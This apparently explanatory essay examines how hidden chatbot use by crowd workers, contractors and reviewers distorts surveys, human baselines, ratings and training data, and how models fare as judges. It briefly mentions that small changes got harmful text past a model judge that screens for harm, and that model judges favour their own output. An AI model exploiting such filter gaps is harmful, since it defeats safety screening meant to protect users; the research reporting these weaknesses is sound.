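Similar wording would matter less if each answer still expressed what the worker thought. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with text from language models. The models' text was more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. People wrote more concretely and emotionally and, Zulkey reports, used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

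That politeness would make a survey underestimate prejudice. If 30 percent of people would describe a group with contempt, but a third of the answers come from a chatbot that never does, only 20 percent of the answers will show contempt. Xu gives the example of a workplace diversity survey, from which an employer might wrongly conclude that discrimination isn't a problem.

The comparison simulates an extreme case, in which a worker submits whatever the chatbot writes. Many workers say they use a model only to help express their thoughts, which might do less harm.

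Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this kind of help by asking 100 Prolific workers to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people without a chatbot. The other 27 relied on it heavily. Their essays were similar to one another in content, and the share that took no side was 68.9 percent higher than in the group without a chatbot. These writers found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the others.

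The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Those with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have used it most, and might have written neutral essays without it.

A second test avoids that problem. Eighty-six university students wrote essays about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, whereas the models made larger changes that mostly went the same way, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason but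 keeps the conclusion. The expert's feedback may have prompted some changes of substance, but it is unlikely to have prompted this one.

In an opinion study, requesters who let workers polish their answers with a model would be wise to collect the unpolished drafts too.

### Human baselines

Researchers often pay crowd workers to take the same test as a language model so they can compare the model's score with a human one. If some workers submit a model's answers, the researchers are partly comparing the model with itself.

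Suppose people would average $h$ on the test, the model averages $m$, and a share $p$ of the supposedly human answers comes from that model. The measured baseline is then

$$b = (1-p)h + pm$$

and the measured gap between the model and people is

$$m - b = (1-p)(m-h)$$

which is the true gap multiplied by $1-p$. With people at 60, the model at 80 and a third of the answers model-written, the baseline is 66.7 and the model's lead is 13.3 points instead of 20. In a small study, the shrunken gap may no longer be statistically significant, and the researchers may report that the model performs about as well as people.

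Workers can also use a different model from the one under test. The table gives the results for a model that scores 80.

| Share of answers that are model-written | Score of the workers' chatbot | Measured human baseline | Measured lead of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 20 |
| 9% | 80 | 61.8 | 18.2 |
| One third | 80 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| One third | 90 | 70 | 10 |

If workers use a chatbot stronger than the model under test, the result can even reverse. Suppose people score 60 and a small model scores 65. If a third of the workers use a chatbot that scores 80, the human baseline rises to 66.7, and the small model appears slightly worse than people. If the workers use the model under test instead, the measured gap shrinks but never changes sign.

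A researcher who knew $p$ could calculate the true human score, but the result depends on $p$. For a measured baseline of 66.7, the true score is 62.2 if a quarter of the answers are model-written and 57.8 if two-fifths are. The calculation also assumes that workers who use a chatbot would otherwise have scored like everyone else, which may not be true.

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) compared how ten language models and 100 Prolific workers described a creature from an alien planet. It scored each description by how many of ten features, such as body symmetry or means of movement, differed in kind from those of Earth's animals. The workers averaged 1.93, while the models' averages ranged from 2.16 to 6.88. The researchers told the workers not to use AI tools or search the web, and excluded two answers whose formatting and subheadings looked suspicious. They acknowledge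 that they could not have detected subtler use, so the workers' average may include some model-written answers.

Hidden chatbot use would make the workers look more like the models, so it would not undermine the study's main finding. If 9 percent of the answers were model-written and scored 4.1, the average for the ten models, the other workers would have averaged about 1.7. Haste would lower the workers' scores, because it shortens descriptions and any feature a worker doesn't mention counts as ordinary. The workers took a median of 11 minutes over a task advertised as taking five. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen don't regard the result as a final human baseline. It may contain both errors, and nobody knows which is larger.

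Collecting answers in person makes secret chatbot use much harder. For *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people played a decision game in a one-hour live session. This method suits small studies better than those that need hundreds of participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to describe how they recruited human baseline participants, how long participants had, and what resources they could use, such as the internet. These details help readers judge a baseline, but developers can report only the resources they know about.

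### Reference texts

Researchers also score models by comparing their output with a reference text. The usual scores are based on shared wording or similar meaning, so they favour output that resembles the reference in style. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, compared human and model summaries with reference summaries written by researchers. The human summaries scored higher on three common measures. If a chatbot had written the references, chatbots would presumably have scored higher, especially the one that wrote them.

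*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It examined about 24,000 English-to-Hindi translations at Amazon, where translators had openly corrected the output of older software. The corrected text was closer to the older software's version 55.3 percent of the time, closer to a newer model's version 23.7 percent, and equally close to both in the remaining cases.

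The team then trained the newer model in several ways and evaluated its translations with BLEU, among other scores. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and the team used the corrected translations as references.

| Version of the newer model | BLEU | Change in share of passages that passed all quality checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.4 | – |
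| Trained to imitate the corrected text | 45.8 | +1.8 points |
| Trained with the team's new method | 36.4 | +14.9 points |

The version with the biggest improvement in quality had the lowest BLEU score of those tested. Another language model ran the quality checks, but professional translators found a similar improvement of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. Part of the mismatch arose because the company's style guide asked for conversational words, while the older translations used formal ones. A crowd worker who tidies up a chatbot's draft is in much the same position as these translators, except that the requester doesn't know there was a draft.

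Human references also have serious faults. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed results from an annual machine translation competition in which annotators mark errors in both the human reference and the machine output. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Between 19 and 87 percent of the reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair and year.

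Some researchers deliberately use model-written references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does so because the summaries supplied with existing datasets are often poor. It cites earlier work in which people preferred model-written summaries to those of freelance writers up to 84 percent of the time. This is reasonable when the researcher knows which model wrote the references and can leave it out of the comparison, which isn't possible when crowd workers have secretly used a chatbot.

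Several references for the same text are also less useful if chatbots wrote them. Researchers collect more than one to cover different good answers, and five nearly identical summaries cover little more than one does.

Automatic scores may not reveal a faulty reference, so an invented name in an otherwise fluent one could easily go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues replaced names in good references with other names and scored the same translations again. Even on the two most robust scores they tested, the translation scored higher against the corrupted reference 23 and 27 percent of the time.

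### Ratings

Raters who consult the same model agree more without necessarily being more accurate. Suppose each rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, with independent mistakes and both answers equally common. Two raters then agree on 58 percent of items ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), and Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.16. If they all copy a chatbot that is also right 70 percent of the time, they agree on everything and alpha is 1. Each rater is as accurate as before, but the majority vote of five raters is right 70 percent of the time instead of 84 percent.

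In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions influence raters. Prolific workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and COVID-19 vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five workers labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggested labels, and others saw no suggestions. The ranges in the table cover three ways of displaying the suggestions.

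| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the workers' majority labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

A researcher with only the second set of labels would think GPT-4 was very good at the task. They might also conclude that data was a common reason for people's decisions about vaccination, even though workers without suggestions rarely saw it in the excerpts.

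Workers moved towards whichever model's suggestions they saw. Other workers saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, and Llama's score rose as much as GPT-4's had, from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' own labels matched less well, with an F1 score of 0.62, and where they disagreed, at least one was wrong. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped workers see the right answers, but that can't fully explain why workers moved towards both models.

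The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster. Workers failed the researchers' two check questions about as often with suggestions as without, so a requester who relied on such checks would not have noticed the influence. But Schroeder and colleagues displayed the suggestions openly and required some workers to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Someone who secretly consults a chatbot to save time may copy it more often than these workers did.

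Professionals with more to lose show a similar effect. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, which prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI. For each paper, they paired one review that the detector Pangram classified as human with one it classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The study's abstract reports a difference of a full point, which doesn't match these averages. The AI-generated reviews were also more than twice as likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work, while the human reviews more often discussed the clarity of the writing. Reviewers who used a chatbot may have been more lenient anyway, but leniency alone wouldn't explain the difference in criteria.

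If raters consult the model under test, it may also favour its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own output, especially when they recognised it. But the effect may be much smaller than it appears. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured bias to the judging models' uncertainty.

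A requester who wants a model's help with ratings can collect the human judgement first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own initial judgements. This keeps the initial human labels independent of the model's and lets the researchers see where they disagree. It works only for help that the requester provides, since a worker can consult a chatbot before giving a first answer.

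### When it doesn't matter who wrote the answer

Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that model use matters less in factual and retrieval tasks, where a correct answer is useful whether a person or a model wrote it.

Models can also detect things that people miss. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* were usually right when they applied a label, but for many labels they found only about half of the cases. In one instance, they missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested the speaker was vegetarian, which the model detected. People can easily confirm such an omission once it is pointed out, but it is much harder to confirm a judgement such as how likable a story is.

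The argument fails when a factual question is meant to measure what people know. If a worker uses a chatbot to answer a general knowledge quiz, even a correct answer is an error in the data, because the requester wanted to find out whether the worker knew it.

Model-written answers also distort scores when they become the key for testing models. Suppose workers copy the answers to 100 questions from a chatbot that gets 90 of them right. If the chatbot repeats those answers when tested against the key, it scores 100. A better model that gets 95 right can score at most 95, because it loses a point each time it corrects one of the chatbot's mistakes.

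## Do model-written answers damage training data?

Model-written answers can damage training data, mainly because developers pay people for knowledge and judgement that their models lack, and a worker's chatbot may lack them too. Press reports make it fairly clear that some people who supply AI companies with training data secretly use chatbots, but none gives a rate. A better-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose quality and variety. It is less likely because developers can prevent the worst of it by keeping the human data they already have.

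### Demonstrations and rankings

A language model first learns to continue text, from a huge collection taken mostly from the web. Developers then use human data to turn it into an assistant. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe the usual procedure, which comes from work at OpenAI:

1. People write demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
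2. People rank several answers to the same prompt. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their rankings.
3. The developer trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Writing demonstrations is a writing task, and ranking answers is a rating task. Secret chatbot use affects them differently.

When a worker submits a chatbot's answer as a demonstration, the new model learns to imitate the chatbot, including its mistakes. This does the most harm on questions that chatbots answer badly, which is where developers most need people. Suppose a developer pays experts to answer 1,000 questions that its own model gets wrong. The experts would get 90 percent right unaided, but the chatbots that some of them use would get only 40 percent right. If a third of the answers come from chatbots, the number of wrong answers rises from 100 to about 267.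 On questions that chatbots answer well, the harm may be small, and the model-written answers may even be better than a hurried worker's. They would probably still be more alike than answers people wrote themselves, as the flagged summaries on Prolific were.

Rankings are more vulnerable, because the developer wants an independent opinion of a model's output. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors working for OpenAI read a real prompt from a ChatGPT user, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. According to internal documents that Cox saw, one aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less likely to flatter people and agree with them. A contractor who asks ChatGPT which reply is better may get a judgement with the same fault that the ratings are supposed to correct.

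A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose people prefer a frank reply to a flattering one 60 percent of the time, while a chatbot picks the frank one only 10 percent of the time. If a third of the judgements come from the chatbot, the frank reply wins

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 60\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10\% = 43\%$$

of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour flattery. In this example, one judgement in five from the chatbot is enough to produce a tie. If the same third of contractors had chosen at random instead, the frank reply would still have won, with 57 percent. A shared bias is therefore worse than plain carelessness, and the reward model carries it over to answers that no person has ranked.

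### OpenAI's contractors

On 22 September 2026, 404 Media reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) is based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, who spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. The table lists separately what the documents and the interviews support.

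| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Projects can include more than ten thousand contractors | Internal document |
| Contractors who review other people's work must not use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation | Internal document; all three contractors said the same about AI in general |
| Reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector | Internal document |
| Employers have dismissed people for using AI | Two contractors |
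| One contractor lost their work after using AI | That contractor, who shared what they presented as a termination letter |
| Mercor prohibits the use of language models and removes people who use them | Company statement |

The ban on Grammarly is stricter than many researchers would want. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, polishing language was among the uses researchers most often accepted. But a reviewer's written feedback may also be training material, and a tool that rewrites it makes the reviewer's judgement harder to recover.

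The document goes too far in calling detectors unreliable. The best ones now very rarely flag human writing, though they can miss most of the text from a new model. Instead of relying on detectors, reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to tell contractors why they suspect AI, because an explanation would help contractors hide it. The concern is reasonable, but without an explanation, an honest contractor under suspicion has nothing specific to answer. For crowd work, Huang and colleagues recommended instead giving a reason for every rejection.

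Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told 404 Media that it hires experts for their judgement, invests heavily in detecting misuse, and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Mercor did not say in the statement how often it removes people for this.

None of the evidence shows what share of workers use AI. One contractor described seeing people use it "all the time" and said that "tons" had "been caught" in a group of thousands. In a project with 10,000 people, a rate of either 1 percent or 30 percent would leave that impression, since even 1 percent would mean 100 offenders. Another contractor said that when colleagues post an example in a chat channel and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. But people post examples they already find suspicious, and the answer is only their colleagues' opinion.

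A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, admitted to either rating at random or deliberately choosing the worst answer, and doubted that it mattered much because hundreds of others were rating too. That may be true of one rater, but it would be much less true of a large group who consulted the same chatbot, because their errors would all be biased in the same direction.

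### Scale AI and Outlier

An earlier report, Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, describes similar problems at Scale AI. It recounts a 2025 Inc. magazine investigation into Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The project was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields, but internal documents obtained by Inc. described a flood of spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text.

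Former contractors said that nobody had checked whether people had the required degrees, and that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them. Scale told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed its safeguards removing spam before it reached customers. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains some of the errors in Google's AI products, but offers no evidence that any of it reached Google's models.

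Scale also owns Outlier, a platform for AI training work. A New Scientist article from mid-2026, quoted in a forum post by Infrapink, describes "Bob", a former Outlier worker who secretly used AI for training tasks and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. Outlier used software that took screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals, and Bob searched these for signs of a chatbot. Bob said management wavered between tolerating AI and banning it.

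Another anonymous worker, "Alice", felt no guilt about using ChatGPT. She found it easy to hide her use by telling the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, such as too many dashes. If many workers do this, reviewers who look for those signs will mostly catch careless users. The screenshots would not show a chatbot used on a phone.

### Safeguards in open datasets

Most instruction datasets that were free to use in early 2023 were openly model-written. Stanford's Alpaca, one of the best known, contained 52,000 questions and answers produced with an OpenAI model. Two projects tried to collect human-written data instead, and both had to keep out answers written by chatbots.

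OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, which removed the financial motive. More than 13,500 people contributed to a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Kilcher and colleagues describe several layers of checks:

- Other volunteers labelled each message for spam, quality and compliance with the guidelines, and the system deleted messages that several people had marked as spam.
- Contributors earned points towards a public ranking, but many of the points for a reply depended on how other people later rated it.
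- A separate "Trollboard" ranked users by the complaints and negative ratings they had received, so that moderators knew whom to check first.
- Moderators could delete one message or everything a user had written.

These checks work well against junk and abuse, but poorly against a good chatbot answer. The guidelines asked for polite, helpful, concise and friendly replies, which is how ChatGPT writes, so other volunteers might well have ranked such a reply highly and earned its contributor more points. Kilcher and colleagues put significant effort into preventing copied responses but acknowledge that some contributors may have automated their entries. A few very active contributors wrote a large share of the messages, so even one of them using a chatbot could have added a great many model-written messages. The dataset openly includes 8,576 synthetic messages, about 5 percent of the total,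 and people using the dataset can leave those out, but not the ones that contributors pasted in secretly.

Databricks, a software company, had its own employees write the training data for its model Dolly 2.0. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), management turned the work into a game in which employees wrote examples and improved one another's. Thousands of them produced about 15,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Databricks told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia.

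An instruction alone is a weak safeguard, but these contributors had less to gain from breaking it than crowd workers do. They already had a salary and wrote only a few examples each on average, and their employer could ask where an answer came from.

Databricks wanted human-written text partly for legal reasons. VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open instruction-following LLM for commercial use* explains that OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its output to build competing products, so a company could not safely sell a model based on Alpaca. An employee who pasted in ChatGPT's answers could have created the same problem for Dolly's data, however good the answers were.

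### How rare cases vanish

The fear of model collapse comes from imagining this process repeated over many generations, with people using each model to write text and developers training the next model on that text. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) gives two causes that Shumailov and colleagues identified when they introduced the term in 2023. A finite sample leaves out some rare cases, and a model never fits its training data perfectly. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that common settings for generating text favour likely wording, so even a perfect model would produce too little rare wording.

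*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the sampling problem with a die. If ten rolls produce no 2 and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never land on 2 again. In ten rolls of a fair die, at least one face is missing 73 percent of the time.

The same thing can happen to an unusual opinion. Suppose one person in 100 holds it, and a model learns from 100 answers that include it once. The model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, and writes 100 new answers from which the next model learns. The first batch of new answers will lack the opinion 37 percent of the time ($0.99^{100}$), and no later model can recover it. The chance that it has vanished then grows:

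| Batches of model-written answers | Chance that the opinion has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Larger batches slow the loss of rare opinions. With 1,000 answers per batch and ten people holding the opinion at the start, the chance of losing it within ten batches is about 18 percent. Common answers survive with either batch size, so a test based on typical questions might not reveal the loss for a long time.

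According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training language models indiscriminately on model-generated data makes the rare parts of the original distribution disappear. *RAG Collapse* describes the later stages, in which the model's choice of words narrows until its text no longer resembles the original training data.

### Adding to human data instead of replacing it

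The main counterargument is that developers can keep the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models collapse when each new batch of synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but not when developers add the new batch to it.

Errors can accumulate when each model learns only from the previous model's answers. Suppose one model estimates the average number of hours people sleep from a batch of human answers, then writes a new batch of the same size, scattered around its estimate. A model that learns only from the new batch inherits the first model's error and adds another of the same typical size. After $k$ batches, counting the human one, the expected squared error is $k$ times the first model's.

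If the developer keeps all the batches, the newest makes up only $1/k$ of the data. Its error therefore moves the estimate only $1/k$ as far and adds $1/k^2$ to the squared error. The total is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{k^2}$$

which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Dey and Donoho, in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), show that the same limit applies to a broad family of statistical models. Nobody has to label which answers are human for this to work, as long as the human ones stay in.

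The table compares both cases with a third, in which people write every batch. The first batch of human answers gives an error of 1.

| Batches | Model-written, each replacing the last | One human, the rest model-written, all kept | All human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Much of the remaining dispute is about which of these columns to compare. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. Some mean that models get worse without limit, which keeping the human data prevents. Others mean that models no longer improve as they would with clean data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of this second, "strong" kind of collapse, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt progress. Both findings can be true. In the example, keeping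 the human batch holds the error below 1.64, but adding nine batches of model-written answers doesn't bring it down to 0.10.

Theorists have also worked out when keeping the data is enough to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions where models collapse arbitrarily fast even though all the data remain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concludes that models always degrade if synthetic data fully replace human data, and that keeping even 1 percent of real data changes this outcome.

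Cox writes that some current models already show signs of collapse. Repetitive output is a fault, but it can have causes other than collapse, such as training many models to please similar raters. Models have kept improving as model-written text has spread across the web, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

For crowd work, the last column matters more than the threat of runaway error. A developer who pays for ten batches of human answers expects an error of 0.10. If a chatbot trained only on the first batch wrote the other nine, the error would be 1.55, about 15 times as high. Real chatbots are trained on far more than one batch, so the actual increase in error is probably smaller, but a developer who already has access to a similar chatbot gains little by buying its answers from a contractor. Keeping old human data doesn't help with new kinds of task. Demonstrations from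 before ChatGPT were almost certainly written by people, but they contain few examples of the work developers now want assistants to do.

### Why developers may use such text deliberately

The strongest objection to the claim that model-written answers damage training data is that developers train on model-written text on purpose, often with good results. If Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples were useful, it isn't obvious why a contractor's model-written example should be harmful, since a model learns the same thing from a sentence whether or not anyone disclosed its source.

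Disclosure changes what a developer can do about model-written answers. A developer who generates its own synthetic data can pick the strongest available model, write careful prompts, and discard the answers that fail a check. If the model turns out to have a recurring flaw, the developer can find its answers and remove them. A contractor may use whatever chatbot is free, and has a reason to disguise the result. *Context Collapse* lists filtering by source among the remedies for collapse, but when contractors don't disclose which answers a model wrote, the developer needs a detector to filter them.

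The amount of model-written data also matters. Suppose a developer wants equal parts human and synthetic data, so it buys 10,000 human answers and generates 10,000 more. If contractors secretly used a chatbot for a third of theirs, only a third of the combined data is human-written. The developer might then misdiagnose why its model performs poorly, or conclude that human data adds little and buy less of it.

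No published experiment has measured how much undisclosed model-written answers from contractors harm a trained model. Translation work by Dhaipule and colleagues at Amazon comes close, because people had corrected drafts from older software and the corrected text still resembled those drafts. Training a newer model to imitate that text improved its translations much less than the team's own method did. Amazon could design a method around the drafts because it knew about them, but a company that believed people had written the text from scratch would have had no reason to try.

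The argument that model-written answers do no damage is weakest for rankings. Developers pay people for rankings to learn where human judgement differs from a model's. If the contractors use a chatbot to answer, their rankings will tend to agree with the model's, and the developer may take this as evidence that it no longer needs the contractors.

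## Experts, models or a mix in place of the crowd

Experts, language models or a mix of the two can replace a crowd, but they measure different things and fail in different ways. The table compares them for 10,000 ratings. It assumes that a story rating costs 24 cents from a crowd worker and 44 cents from a teacher, and that a model's label costs 0.3 cents, its price in 2023.

| Who rates | Approximate cost | What the ratings measure | Main way they fail |
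|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | $2,400 | What ordinary readers think, if they read with care | Haste and hidden chatbot use |
| Experts | $4,400 | A professional standard | Too few people, with similar training |
| Model | $30 | How one model applies the instructions | The same mistake on thousands of items |
| Model, plus experts on 500 items | $250 | The experts' average, estimated | The human labels aren't human |

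### Experts and small teams

Training makes people more consistent when a task has clear rules. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave Mechanical Turk workers and political science students the same written instructions for labelling tweets and news articles. Two students trained by the team gave a text the same label 79 percent of the time on average, compared with 56 percent for two workers, although all the workers had Amazon's Masters status. Training was not enough for every task, as the team also tried and failed to have people label the news articles by stance, topic and policy angle.

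Experts can agree much more after seeing one another's scores. In SummEval, the set of summary ratings that Narayanan reanalysed, the three experts had an alpha of 0.41 after their first round and 0.71 after a second, in which they could see their colleagues' first scores. The crowd workers, who rated once and alone, reached 0.49, so after one round the experts looked less reliable than the crowd. Some of the rise in the experts' alpha probably came from correcting lapses, and some may have come from deferring to colleagues, which raises agreement without improving judgement. A requester who lets experts revise their scores this way should keep the first scores and ask for a reason for each change.

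Even highly qualified people often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on about 22.5 percent of cases when judging whether chatbots' answers to medical questions met set criteria. Matching cases to specialists would probably not have reduced disagreement, since none of 300 comparisons between specialties showed a significant difference.

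The best reason to use a small team may be that someone can supervise it. One researcher who answered the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group and regular random checks of its work. A supervisor can ask an annotator to explain a rating or to do a few more in person, which is hard to arrange with an anonymous worker.

Credentials don't provide the same protection. OpenAI's contractors lost work for using AI, some reviewers for a leading AI conference submitted AI-generated reviews despite a ban, and nine of the 155 researchers in the survey used AI to fill in part of it, which was allowed.

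Higher pay doesn't rule out model use either. An expert on a fixed fee gains from finishing faster, as a crowd worker does, and a larger fee makes the shortcut more valuable. The expert also has more to lose, but only if someone checks the work. Paying by the hour removes the reward for finishing early, though a tired annotator may still use a model to save effort.

### ChatGPT as a labeller in 2023

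Gilardi and colleagues also gave their instructions to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. The 6,183 texts were 2,382 tweets about content moderation, 1,856 tweets by members of the US Congress, 1,606 news articles, and 339 newer tweets that ChatGPT could not have seen in training. Depending on the text, the task was to decide:

- whether it was relevant to content moderation, or to politics;
- which of six topics it covered;
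- whether it favoured keeping or repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation;
- whether it presented content moderation as a problem or a solution;
- which of 14 policy angles it took.

ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. ChatGPT's accuracy on the relevance questions was still only 59 to 83 percent.

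ChatGPT gave the same label on two runs 91 percent of the time at its default setting and 97 percent of the time at a less random one. Gilardi and colleagues compare this with the students' 79 percent, but the figures aren't equivalent, because the students' figure measures agreement between two people, who may read a tweet differently. Running one model twice is more like asking one person the same question again.

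The result doesn't extend to open-ended judgement because of how Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy. They treated the students' label as correct and counted only texts on which both students agreed. This was fair to both the workers and ChatGPT, but it dropped about a fifth of the texts, presumably the hardest.

In an open-ended task, the same rule could drop nearly everything. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe changes to their code. Six people had scored how well each message described the change, and all six gave the same score to only 34 messages.

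A requester may also need to know how much readers disagree. If 60 percent of readers like a story and 40 percent don't, a model that nearly always repeats its first verdict will miss the opinion of one group.

### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Later work found that high accuracy isn't enough, even in labelling tasks. Suppose two newspapers each criticise the government in 30 percent of their articles. A model labels the first newspaper's articles perfectly, but marks 10 percent of the second's neutral articles as critical because of that newspaper's blunt style. The second newspaper then appears to criticise the government in 37 percent of its articles. The model labels 96.5 percent of all the articles correctly, yet with 2,000 from each newspaper, the false difference is highly statistically significant.

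Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missed effects were more common than false positives.

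The risk varied from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models classifying ideology. It was no lower on tasks where people agreed well with one another, so high human agreement doesn't guarantee that a model's labels are safe to use. Careful prompting made almost no difference on average. But a researcher who wanted to mislead could have tried the available models with a few rewordings of the prompt and picked the result they liked. They could have produced a significant result for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of 68.3 percent of the real effects.

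These models are now old, and better ones probably make fewer mistakes. But as the newspaper example shows, the damage depends on whether the mistakes are spread evenly across the groups a researcher compares, and a better model's mistakes can still be uneven.

### The case against models as judges

Researchers call a model that rates text a judge. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that enthusiasm for such judges has outrun the evidence, and question four assumptions:

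1. Models can stand in for people. Researchers usually defend this by showing that a model's scores correlate with human ones. But studies define qualities such as fluency differently or not at all, so the human scores may be a poor standard.
2. Models are capable evaluators. Some apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions, or confuse one criterion with another. The order and length of answers can sway them. In one test of models that screen for harmful text, small changes got up to 100 percent of it past a judge.
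3. Models make evaluation possible on a large scale. Developers also use judges to produce training data, so a new model may learn what its judge likes. Judges also tend to favour models related to them.
4. Models are cheap. The price leaves out their energy and water use, and the income that crowd workers lose.

On the last point, Chehbouni and colleagues draw a parallel with Mechanical Turk. Researchers once praised it, too, as cheap and scalable, but its data quality later declined and its low pay drew criticism.

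SummEval's human raters scored fluency, defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, on a scale from 1 to 5, with five summaries in front of them at once. Of three later studies that tested models on the same data, one wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but described low scores as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition. All three could report how closely a model's fluency scores matched the human ones, even though the models and the raters had been given different instructions.

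This first objection is the strongest, because better models don't remove it. But if the human scores are a poor standard, a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

The objection that LLM judges are biased is weaker than it was. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a clear preference for longer answers in cheap models but none in the leading ones. A requester therefore has to test the particular judge, because biases differ between models.

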